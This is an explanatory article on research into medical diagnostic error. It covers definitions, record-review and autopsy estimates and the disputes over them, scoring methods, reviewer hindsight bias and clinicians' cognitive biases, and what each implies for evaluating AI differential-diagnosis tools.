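# What research on diagnostic error teaches about evaluating AI differential diagnoses

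## Diagnosis, diagnostic error and AI second opinions

A diagnosis is an explanation of a person's health problem, or the process of reaching one. Much of that process is choosing among conditions with similar symptoms. Chest pain, for example, can come from the heart, the lungs, the gullet or a strained muscle. Doctors have long asked colleagues for a second opinion in doubtful cases, and since the 1960s programmers have tried to write software that gives one. Patients can now also get such opinions from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to an AI chatbot for health information in the past year.

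An AI second opinion is usually a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, commonly ordered by likelihood or urgency. Judging whether it helps requires some knowledge of how clinicians diagnose patients without it and how they go wrong.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an expert committee's report for the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and repeat these steps until the explanation is good enough to act on.

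A man of sixty sees a doctor about pain in his upper abdomen. The doctor takes his history, asking when the pain comes, what eases it, which illnesses run in the family and what medicines he takes. The man takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, so an ulcer becomes a good guess. The doctor then examines him, pressing on the abdomen and looking for yellowing of the eyes. By now the doctor has a differential diagnosis, if only in mind. It might include an ulcer, gallstones, an inflamed pancreas, heart disease causing pain lower down than usual and, less probably, pancreatic cancer.

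The doctor next picks tests that would tell the candidate diagnoses apart. Research cited by the National Academies committee found that primary care clinicians were unsure which laboratory test to order in about 15% of diagnostic visits. The committee judged the laboratory analysis itself to be the step least prone to error. As results come in, the doctor narrows the list. When one or two candidates remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one explains every sign and fits the patient's age and risks, and whether the patient could have two diseases at once.

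The doctor can act without being certain of the diagnosis, for example by prescribing a drug that reduces stomach acid and asking the man to come back in a few weeks. If the pain has gone, an ulcer becomes more likely. If it persists and he has lost weight, cancer becomes more likely and a scan becomes urgent. The response to treatment therefore informs the diagnosis, and a wrong first guess may do no harm if the doctor treats it as provisional and revises it in time.

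The committee counts referral to another clinician as a way of gathering information, and an AI second opinion fits most naturally there. But a human consultant can retake the history and examine the patient, while software has to work with what someone typed in or what is already in the medical record.

### What counts as a diagnostic error

The National Academies committee expected most people to experience a diagnostic error in their lifetime. It defined such an error as a failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient.

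Accuracy is the most familiar part. An explanation is inaccurate if it differs from the patient's true condition or is imprecise or incomplete. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, gives the example of a doctor who attributes abdominal pain to a stomach ulcer when the patient has pancreatic cancer. Timeliness depends on the problem. Some diagnoses reasonably take weeks or months, but someone with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath needs an answer within minutes or hours. Communication was the new element in 2015. The committee reasoned that an accurate explanation doesn't help patients who never hear it, because neither they nor anyone else can act on it.

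Other researchers define diagnostic error differently. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists several definitions and reports that the field still has no shared one. Mark Graber and colleagues judge a diagnosis against more definitive information that emerges later, and count it as wrong if the doctor made another diagnosis before the correct one. Hardeep Singh and colleagues count only missed opportunities, given the evidence available at the time. If the man with abdominal pain had a tumour too small for any scan to show at his first visit, and his doctor diagnosed an ulcer, Graber's definition, read literally, would count that as an error and Singh's would not. Whether an AI tool "prevents errors" can therefore depend on the definition used.

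The National Academies definition also leaves out two things that matter for evaluating AI. The first is a near miss, a failure that a later step repairs. The second is overdiagnosis, the discovery of a condition that would probably never have troubled the person, which shows up only in statistics on whole populations. A tool might add pancreatic cancer to the list of possible diagnoses for hundreds of people with indigestion. Most of them have a scan that shows no cancer, and their doctors end up with the right explanation. By the definition, none of these people has suffered a diagnostic error, though many have been frightened and some have a harmless cyst to worry about. A study that counts only errors will miss much of this harm.

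Of the kinds of error the definition covers, a list of diagnoses bears most directly on inaccuracy. It can affect whether the doctor thinks of the right condition, which is one step towards an accurate diagnosis. It may improve timeliness by prompting the right test sooner, or harm it by sending the doctor after seven wrong conditions first. It does little for communication, because a list of eight possibilities gives the patient information but doesn't explain what is wrong. It also can't recover a lost test result or make up for a question the doctor forgot to ask.

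### The main types of tool

Symptom checkers are websites and apps, mostly for the public. Rule-based ones ask the user a series of questions and return possible conditions, advice on where to seek care, or both. Developers write the rules beforehand, so the same answers produce the same results, but the app can't take in details it doesn't ask about.

Diagnostic decision-support programs are older and serve clinicians. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the longest-lived, DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the 1980s. It holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and over 6,100 clinical findings, with data on how the two relate. A doctor picks findings from the program's fixed vocabulary and gets a ranked list of diseases, and clicking on a disease shows which findings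 support it. When the findings are vague, the program ranks common diseases above rare ones. Its mistakes can be traced. For example, it missed a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, because its data counted three weeks of pain too heavily against that diagnosis. Isabel, a later British program, accepts free text and matches it statistically against written descriptions of diseases.

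General LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let users describe a problem in their own words and discuss it. Yam (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that people use them to help diagnose themselves and to understand laboratory results, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. This is evidence of satisfaction, but few users can check whether the answer was right. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same description on different occasions, and can state something false as fluently as something true.

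LLM tools inside medical records can read the notes, test results and letters that a clinic already holds, so nobody has to type in the case. They may also offer a diagnosis without waiting for a request, but doctors who receive too many prompts learn to dismiss them. Records also contain the doctor's own conclusions and clues to them, so a model may be picking up what the doctor already suspected. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn against testing a model that identifies sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records that already show the patient receiving antibiotics.

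### Why the older programs changed so little

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed that diagnosis could follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability as evidence arrives. In the early 1970s a program by the surgeon Timothy de Dombal, which covered only acute abdominal pain, got 91.8% of its diagnoses right, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see the patient. Programs that covered all of internal medicine did less well. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1994) tested DXplain and three other programs on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had drawn from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, depending on the program. Only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant, but each program produced about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought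 of.

*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) pooled the research available by 2015 and found that the programs included the right diagnosis somewhere on their lists 70% of the time. Some older programs listed more than 40 conditions per case, which left clinicians with a lot to sift through. Clinicians' diagnoses improved slightly when they could revise them after consulting a program, but in one experiment users removed the right diagnosis from their own lists after about 6% of consultations. Only three of the 36 articles in the review covered real-time use with patients.

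To use one of these programs in a working clinic, a doctor had to notice that he or she needed help and then find the time to get it. One early program could take up to four hours per case. Isabel cut that to a few minutes or less, but doctors in one study still rarely used it. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006), Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues put Isabel on the computers of four English children's assessment units and told junior doctors to use it whenever they felt unsure. Over five months, the doctors tried to open it in 8.6% of eligible assessments and, largely because of technical barriers, looked at its advice in only 30% of those attempts.

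Doctors who did look at the advice seem to have benefited. Four senior paediatricians had listed the diagnoses that a safe assessment of each child must include. The doctors' lists omitted at least one of these in 45.2% of 104 cases before they consulted Isabel and in 32.7% afterwards. Some of that gain may have come from thinking twice, since every doctor had a chance to revise and there was no comparison group. The advice prompted a doctor to consider the hospital's eventual diagnosis in only three of the 104 cases. Optional use also has a weakness that a faster program would not fix, because a doctor who is confident and wrong has no reason to open it.

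*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit even when doctors were reminded to use the software, which suggests that neglect is not the whole explanation. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without a version of Isabel, and nurses reminded doctors to consult it. Among 1,204 patients, 18% had a sign of possible diagnostic trouble within two weeks, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned return to care, whether or not their doctors had the program. The researchers point out that in a written case the relevant facts are already on the page, so only the reasoning can fail. An emergency doctor collects the facts piecemeal, amid interruptions, and may never collect the one that matters. The trial's doctors also discussed every patient with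 a senior colleague, and this second opinion may have left the software less to add.

### How researchers score a tool

The simplest measures apply to a tool that gives a yes or no answer about one illness. If 20 out of 100 people with a cough have pneumonia, the base rate is 20%. The base rate is how common a condition is among the people being assessed, before anyone considers their individual findings. The tool might give these results.

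| | Tool flags pneumonia | Tool does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people with pneumonia | 18 | 2 |
| 80 people without it | 16 | 64 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the illness whom the tool flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the illness whom it does not flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%. A patient who has just received a warning cares about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have pneumonia. Here it is 18 of 34, about 53%. Nearly half the warnings are false alarms, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity look good and the illness is common in this group. For rarer illnesses, the positive predictive value can be very low. The National Academies committee cites clinicians who took a false positive HIV test in a low-risk patient as proof of infection.

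Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the least helpful of these figures. The tool's accuracy is 82%, but a tool that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 80% accurate and miss every case.

Lists name many conditions at once, so they need another measure. Top-k accuracy is how often the right diagnosis appears among the first k entries. Feldman and colleagues compared DXplain with two LLMs from early 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 36 hard, unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain had the right diagnosis in its first 25 entries in 72% of cases, GPT-4 in 64% and Gemini in 58%. For the first five entries, the figures were 39%, 36% and 22%. With so few cases, none of the gaps was statistically significant, and the lead authors belong to the DXplain team. The LLMs are also far behind today's. But whatever the model, a longer list can raise the score and never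 lower it, and a list of 25 that includes the right diagnosis is not penalized for its 24 wrong ones. The score is also not very stable. Another researcher gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the right answer in its first six entries 61% of the time, much higher than the 36% Feldman and colleagues found for the first five. Differences in the prompt or the scoring may explain this.

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A tool under-triages when it tells a person with a heart attack to see a doctor next week, and over-triages when it sends a person with a strained muscle to hospital. It can name the wrong disease and still get the urgency right. If an app mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a heart attack, for example, the person should call an ambulance either way.

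A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels a hundred diagnoses "80% likely", about eighty should prove correct. If only fifty do, it is over-confident, as several studies cited by McKinney and colleagues found LLMs to be. This matters because a reader with no other way to judge a suggestion will rely on the stated confidence.

All these scores depend on a reference standard, the answer that researchers take as correct, and its quality varies from an autopsy finding to a billing code. They also measure only the tool's output. McKinney and colleagues refer to a ladder of evidence that begins with tests on existing cases, moves to silent use, in which a tool runs on current patients without guiding their care, and ends with randomised comparison against routine care. Much of what researchers know about diagnosis comes from other kinds of work,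 such as record reviews, patient surveys and experiments on clinicians' reasoning. The question for each kind is what it can show about whether patients end up better off with the tool than without it, taking false alarms into account.

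## How record reviews, autopsies and legal claims count diagnostic errors

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) reports that published estimates of how many Americans are seriously harmed by diagnostic errors each year range from 40,000 to 4 million. Much of that variation comes from how researchers look for errors and which patients they study. The same choices affect how an AI tool scores, because evaluators can credit a tool with catching an error only after someone has decided that an error occurred.

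### Autopsies

An autopsy lets a pathologist compare the disease in the body with the diagnosis the doctors were treating. For many diseases, it is the most definitive check available. From published hospital autopsy studies, Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that misdiagnosis caused 8.4% of hospital deaths, with a margin of error from 5.2% to 13.1%. That would be about 82,000 deaths a year in US hospitals.

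Few deaths now lead to an autopsy. *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* reports that the recommended rate for teaching institutions is at least 25% of hospital deaths, but the usual rate is around 10% or lower. If doctors and families ask for an autopsy mainly when a death puzzles them, missed diagnoses will be overrepresented among the cases examined. Autopsies also leave out every error that the patient survived. They can't settle whether doctors overlooked something they could have seen, because a clot that caused no symptoms until the hour of death counts as a discrepancy between the clinical and autopsy diagnoses even though the doctors may have made no mistake.

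### Records picked out by a warning sign

Surviving patients leave too many records to read in full, so researchers choose a warning sign, or trigger, and read only the records that contain it. Raffel, Kantor and colleagues (2020) reviewed adults who were readmitted to one urban teaching hospital within seven days of discharge. Based largely on that study, Dalal, Plombon and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, expected harmful diagnostic errors in about 5% of patients who neither died nor went to intensive care. The choice of trigger strongly affects how many diagnostic errors a review finds. Dalal and colleagues cite a study of 11 hospitals that used a general trigger tool, meant to find any kind of medical harm. Only ten of the nearly 1,000 harmful events it found were diagnostic errors.

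*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and newer count that used insurance claims instead of records. It covered 302,837 emergency hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 and over for one of ten dangerous conditions, such as stroke, heart attack or spinal abscess (a pocket of infection near the spinal cord). In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had seen the patient and sent them home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits must have been unrelated to the later illness. To estimate how many, the researchers picked random dates for similar patients and found that 1.2% had made such a visit in the nine days before. Subtracting this background rate left 3.2% (the figures are rounded).

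The figure rises to 5.3% when the time window is 30 days instead of nine. It also varies by disease, from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding inside the skull to 15.6% for spinal abscess. Lin and colleagues call these "potential" errors because insurance claims don't show what information the first doctor had.

In their data, patients whom an emergency department had first sent home were slightly more likely overall to die within 30 days of admission (15.7% against 14.9%). Among patients with spontaneous bleeding inside the skull, however, those first sent home were less likely to die (31.5% against 37.5%). This doesn't mean that the missed diagnosis protected them. Doctors probably recognise the most severe cases at once and miss milder ones, which have a better outlook anyway. Comparing patients whose doctors followed an AI suggestion with patients whose doctors ignored it has the same problem,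 since the two groups may have differed in severity from the start.

### Reviews of deaths, intensive-care transfers and ordinary admissions

In a structured review, trained clinicians read the whole record and judge the diagnostic process step by step. Andrew Auerbach, Jeffrey Schnipper and colleagues had pairs of doctors do this for 2,428 patients at 29 US hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care (Brigham and Women's Hospital, *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors*, 2024). The reviewers found an error in 23% of cases and judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. Most errors were in assessing the patient or in ordering and interpreting tests. Schnipper pointed out that the two are linked, because a doctor who hasn't thought of the right disease won't order the right tests.

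The 23% applies to patients for whom something had already gone badly wrong, and Schnipper said it does not give the overall frequency of errors in hospital. Dalal and colleagues tried to estimate that frequency at one Boston hospital. They sorted 9,147 general medical patients into four groups, sampled the riskier groups more heavily and reviewed 675 cases. They found harmful errors in 28.5% of patients who went to intensive care, 12.8% of those who died within 90 days, 7.7% of those with other complications or a complicated stay, and 5.7% of the rest. After weighting each group by its true size, they estimated that harmful errors affected 7.2% of all patients. Errors that caused major or fatal harm affected 1.1%.

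The weighting also changes where most errors appear to happen. Intensive-care transfers had the highest rate, but there were only 130 of them. Multiplying each group's rate by its size puts roughly 580 of about 660 harmful errors among patients who neither died nor needed intensive care. This estimate is rough because the reviewers found only 29 errors in the 404 records they read from the two groups of such patients. Still, researchers who test a diagnostic aid only on deaths and intensive-care transfers may leave out most of the harm it could prevent.

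Other studies of hospital patients found both higher and lower rates. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports an error, harmful or not, in 52 of 347 patients (15%). Older reviews put the rate of harmful errors at 0.7%. Dalal and colleagues consider that too low because the underlying studies mostly looked at severe outcomes and so missed milder harm.

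### Legal claims

Malpractice claims cover the errors that patients or their families discovered and chose to pursue. Diagnosis accounts for 63% of claims against general practitioners in the UK, according to *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*. In the US, a team led by David Newman-Toker studied ten years of claims from a database that holds about 30% of the national total. Cancers, infections, and vascular events such as strokes and clots together accounted for about three-quarters of the serious harm in those claims.

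Legal claims can show which missed diseases do the most damage, but they can't give an error rate because they leave out patients whose doctors got the diagnosis right and the many who never sued. A rate requires a count of everyone at risk. One English estimate that includes this count makes the problem look much smaller. For every 100,000 people followed for a year in primary care, about 36 suffered significant avoidable harm, and diagnostic error was responsible for around 60% of it, or about 21 people.

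### National estimates and the dispute over them

The usual figure for US outpatient care comes from Hardeep Singh and colleagues, who combined several observational studies and estimated that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of adults, or 12 million people, each year. AHRQ describes half of these errors as potentially harmful. Lin and colleagues, citing the same work, make the much stronger claim that nearly half cause serious harm.

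The most ambitious estimate, by Newman-Toker and colleagues, is that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the chance that such an error leads to death or permanent disability. Of about 952,000 strokes a year, for example, doctors miss or diagnose late 17.5%, or 166,000, and 94,000 patients are seriously harmed as a result. The same calculation for the other 14 diseases, and for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had found that these three categories cause 75.8% of serious harm from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to include all other diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to just over a million.

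The editorial *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), in the same journal, welcomed the work but questioned the figure used throughout the calculation for the chance that a diagnostic error does serious harm. That figure averages 30.8% before adjustment for each disease and comes from five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the ones that ended badly. A third relied on voluntary incident reports, which miss many events. The other two reviewed records chosen by triggers, which favour patients who came to harm. The editorial also argued that without a comparison group of similar patients who were diagnosed correctly, researchers can say that errors contributed to the harm but not that they caused it.

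The editorial's other main objection is to counting secondary diagnoses, the conditions a hospital lists in addition to the main one. US hospitals have a financial reason to record many of these, and missing one is probably less dangerous than missing a main diagnosis. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think is closer to the truth. They still regard half a million people a year as a problem that demands action.

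Newman-Toker and colleagues had published the lower figure themselves. They defend the higher one with a separate calculation, built up by care setting instead of by disease, that gave about 855,000. That calculation is not fully independent, because it draws partly on an earlier, disputed review of emergency departments that Newman-Toker also led.

That review, *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* by Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022), estimated that 5.7% of emergency patients receive an incorrect diagnosis, 2.0% suffer harm because of it and 0.3% suffer serious harm. At 130 million visits a year, that is 7.4 million misdiagnosed patients, 2.6 million harmed and about 370,000 seriously harmed, the totals given in *Several Groups Deeply Concerned About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report*. *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* records that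 ten emergency medicine organisations signed a letter of protest. The letter, which the American Academy of Emergency Medicine published in *AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, accused the review of "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions". Lin and colleagues object more specifically that the overall totals come from four small studies, none from the US.

On the other side, the review itself describes diagnostic accuracy in emergency departments as high overall, and Newman-Toker and colleagues maintain that measured error rates are similar in the US, the UK and Western Europe, which would make foreign studies a reasonable guide. The newer American data don't settle the matter. Lin and colleagues found potential errors in 5.7% of stroke admissions even with a 30-day window, about a third of the 17.5% in the national estimate. But they could count only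 patients who went home and later came back, so they would not have counted a stroke that an emergency doctor missed and a ward doctor recognised the next day, or a patient who died at home. The national totals are best read as rough indications of scale. The rival methods agree that some diseases, such as spinal abscess, are much easier to miss than others, so that finding is firmer.

### Hindsight and disagreement among reviewers

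Most people who review a case for errors know how it ended, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision more harshly because of a bad outcome. In an experiment by Laura Zwaan and colleagues, reviewers looking for cognitive biases in case histories saw more of them when the outcome was bad.

Ordinary review procedures leave room for this bias. When the Boston reviewers were unsure about a case, they looked at return visits, readmissions and deaths up to 90 days after admission. This is a sensible way to learn what was wrong with the patient, but it means the reviewers knew the outcome when they judged the doubtful cases, where bias can have the most effect.

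Reviewers also disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of Boston reviewers working separately reached 0.52. Their joint verdicts reached 0.87 when compared with an expert panel's, but the panel had the reviewers' own forms to work from.

Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, set an easier task. They asked two emergency doctors whether the diagnoses of the 1,204 patients in the Swiss trial of diagnostic software had materially changed within two weeks. After practising on 40 cases and discussing them with a senior colleague, the doctors reached a kappa of 0.4 on the next 100. If two reviewers each marked ten of 100 cases as errors, a kappa of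 0.4 would mean that they had only about five in common. The doctors' agreement was still far better than the kappas of 0.00 to 0.04 that Marcin and colleagues cite from earlier work. Only one doctor classified each remaining patient, so most of the 101 changed diagnoses (8.4% of patients) probably rest on a single doctor's opinion.

### Grading an AI second opinion

A diagnosis taken from the patient's chart is not an independent reference standard, because the first doctor's guess influenced which tests the patient had. If a model suggests a disease that nobody looked for, graders who rely on the chart will mark it wrong, even if the patient has it. Missing follow-up can also hide errors. Of the 1,204 Swiss patients, 303 had no later care on record, and the researchers assumed that their diagnoses had not changed. Some may have had a different illness that cleared up by itself, in which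 case the original doctor's wrong diagnosis would count as correct, and so would the same answer from software.

To limit hindsight bias, one grader can judge whether the list of diagnoses was reasonable, seeing only what the doctor knew at the time. A second grader can then compare the list with the final diagnosis. Neither should know whether a doctor or a model wrote the list. This matters when doctors' ratings of errors are the main outcome, as in a study of Kenyan clinics discussed later.

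Graders also need to know whether they are scoring the final diagnosis or the process that led to it. Marcin and colleagues tested a program that measures how far apart two diagnoses are in the International Classification of Diseases. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 263 patients, including all 101 whose diagnosis the doctors thought had materially changed. Of the other 162, 88 had received a more precise version of the first diagnosis, and 60 had developed an unforeseeable complication. Even a real change of diagnosis may not mean that anyone made a mistake. The original trial's signs of possible trouble were similarly imperfect, as reviewers found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 54% of the patients with such a sign and in 4% of those without.

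A score based only on the final label therefore rewards a lucky guess and penalises a sensible list made before the disease was recognisable. Grading the reasoning would be fairer, but this is hard with an LLM. McKinney and colleagues cite a study in which cutting short a model's written reasoning, or inserting mistakes into it, often left the final answer unchanged. A grader can judge whether such an explanation would be useful to a doctor, but a useful explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

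Checking thousands of lists by hand is slow, so researchers often use another LLM to grade them. McKinney and colleagues advise using the same grading model throughout a study and choosing one from a different family than the models under test, since models can be strongly biased toward answers from their own family. They also recommend that people check a sample of the grades and compare the LLM's agreement with human graders to the agreement among the humans. That last comparison can make the LLM look more accurate than it is. If two doctors agree with a kappa of only 0.4, an LLM can match that level of agreement and still often be wrong. An LLM may repeat one kind of mistake, such as accepting vague answers, across the whole test, whereas the individual errors of several doctors may partly cancel out. LLM graders can also show hindsight bias, as a later section explains.

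The last choice is which patients to include. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that a patient with a dangerous disease has about an 11% chance of a missed or late diagnosis. A person who visits a doctor for any reason has a less than 0.1% chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis. In a test on 1,000 people with dangerous diseases, a tool would have about 110 errors to correct. In 1,000 ordinary visits, it would have, on average, less than one serious harm to prevent, but it would still produce 1,000 lists of possible diagnoses. If 2% of those lists led to an unnecessary scan, 20 people would have one.

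The national estimates leave out the harm from false alarms because Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only missed and delayed diagnoses. They warn, however, that finding more disease while raising more false alarms should not count as better diagnosis. Lin and colleagues report that efforts to stop doctors missing spinal abscesses have led to more testing but not more accurate diagnosis. A test set made up entirely of missed cases can't expose that kind of failure, because every patient in it has a disease to find.

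## Experiments on reasoning biases in clinicians and in AI models

Record reviews can show that a doctor missed a disease, but they rarely show why. Experiments test possible reasons one at a time. Researchers give doctors a patient's story, change a detail that should not affect the diagnosis, and see whether their diagnoses change. Psychologists call the effect a cognitive bias when such details shift people's judgement in a predictable direction.

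Research on diagnosis has focused on three of these biases. Anchoring means giving too much weight to early information or a first impression. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before checking the reasonable alternatives. An AI second opinion might counter all three by naming a disease the doctor has stopped considering. But the AI model could also have its own biases or pick up the doctor's, and researchers have started to run the same kinds of tests on AI models.

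### Recently seen cases

In 2009, 36 junior doctors in Rotterdam judged the diagnoses of six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases quickly, on first impression. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues reported in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) that second-year trainees averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. These trainees also gave the earlier, now wrong, diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it as when they had not.

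The first-year trainees did the reverse, scoring 2.03 on the lookalikes and 1.42 on the others. With only 18 doctors in each year, neither result is very secure. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used Mamede's method on 117 junior doctors in the Netherlands and the US. Mamede was on the team, but this time the recent cases had no significant effect. Other experiments have produced the bias, including one in which doctors had only read a description of a disease. Reading a list of diseases that an AI tool suggested for one patient might therefore influence how a doctor diagnoses the next, though these experiments didn't test that.

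Seeing a recent case can also help. In two dermatology experiments, people diagnosed a skin disease more accurately when they had already seen an example of it. Teaching doctors to ignore recent cases would remove this benefit along with the errors.

### A mention of heart failure

Heart failure and a blood clot in the lung can both make a person breathless. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in the records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

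Doctors tested 8.8% of patients for a lung clot when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not. These figures are adjusted for differences in the patients' health and compare visits to the same doctor. Among patients who were tested, those whose note mentioned heart failure waited about 15 minutes longer for the test. The share of all patients found to have a clot within 30 days was almost the same with the mention (1.2%) as without it (1.1%), so the mention gave doctors no reason to test less often.

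The study did not randomize the notes, however. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots, and the researchers could adjust only for what the records contained. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the note.

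The effect on diagnosis was also small. Emergency doctors found a clot during the visit in 0.08% of patients whose note mentioned heart failure and in 0.23% of the others. That gap amounts to about seven patients over eight years, and the data don't show whether the delay harmed them. At those rates, doctors would have had to test about 30 more patients for each clot found sooner. In both groups, most clots were found after the emergency visit. Ly and colleagues think anchoring contributes only slightly to late diagnosis.

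An earlier study by Ly of the same hospitals found that after doctors saw a patient with a lung clot, they tested later patients for clots more often, a pattern that fits availability bias. Bias can therefore lead to too much testing as well as too little.

### Stopping too soon

Premature closure is simple to test in radiology. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest images and found cases in which a radiologist spotted one abnormality and then missed a second.

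Most of the evidence that premature closure matters in practice comes from looking back at errors. Mark Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors and linked about two-thirds of them to a cognitive bias, chiefly premature closure. But almost any missed diagnosis looks like premature closure afterwards, because the doctor stopped before reaching the right answer. In the hindsight experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, experts identified twice as many biases when the diagnosis was wrong, and they hardly ever agreed on which ones were present.

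### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Most researchers accept that doctors think in two ways. In fast thinking, a diagnosis comes to mind automatically, largely from experience, while in slow thinking, doctors work through the evidence deliberately. Researchers disagree about which of the two causes errors.

The emergency doctor Pat Croskerry has long argued that biases in fast thinking are a major cause of diagnostic error. In *Cognitive debiasing 1*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) describe the remedy as a deliberate switch to slow thinking to check the first impression before acting on it. They list tiredness, lack of sleep and mental overload among the conditions that make biases more likely. This view is still widely taught. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine trainees, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather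 than lack of knowledge.

In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue instead that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that the cause is doctors' inability to call on the right knowledge when they need it.

Haste does not seem to be the main cause of diagnostic errors. In three experiments, doctors or students told to be careful and thorough were as accurate as those told to go as quickly as they could. Extreme time pressure did cause novices to make more errors. Staal and colleagues found that doctors spent an average of 115 seconds on cases they got right and 129 seconds on cases they got wrong. This is weaker evidence, because easy cases take less time and are more often diagnosed correctly.

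Part of the dispute is about words. Suppose an emergency doctor knows that a blood clot in the lung can cause breathlessness but doesn't consider one because the nurse's note says "heart failure". Croskerry could call this anchoring, and Norman could say that the doctor failed to retrieve the relevant knowledge. Both descriptions fit, but the first leads to teaching doctors to be wary of first impressions, and the second to teaching them which findings distinguish a clot from worsening heart failure. Researchers can compare these remedies directly.

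### Which remedies have worked

General training about biases has had poor results. Two courses for medical students in emergency departments and a workshop for trainee family doctors taught participants to recognise biases, but none of the three improved diagnosis. A year-long course for junior doctors made them better at defining and identifying biases on a written test, but the researchers didn't measure whether they diagnosed patients any better.

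Ginsburg reads the research as mixed but leaning in favour of training. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026), a teaching guide, cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases. But the study was not fully randomised, and the researchers had built common biases into the cases, so the trained students had a good idea what to look for.

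Reconsidering a diagnosis doesn't achieve much by itself. Sandra Monteiro and colleagues let junior doctors return to any case they wanted to reconsider. The doctors had misdiagnosed about half the cases, and they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those, probably because they had nothing new to base a different diagnosis on.

Structured reflection has done better. The doctor lists the findings that fit the first diagnosis and those that don't, names alternatives, and checks each of them in the same way. In the Rotterdam experiment, reflection raised the second-year trainees' average on the lookalike cases from 1.55 to 2.03. Some of this gain may have come from the second attempt alone, because no group tried again without the method. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes an experiment in which conscious deliberation improved junior doctors' diagnoses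 of complex cases but made medical students' diagnoses worse. This fits Norman's view, since reflection can only bring out what a person already knows.

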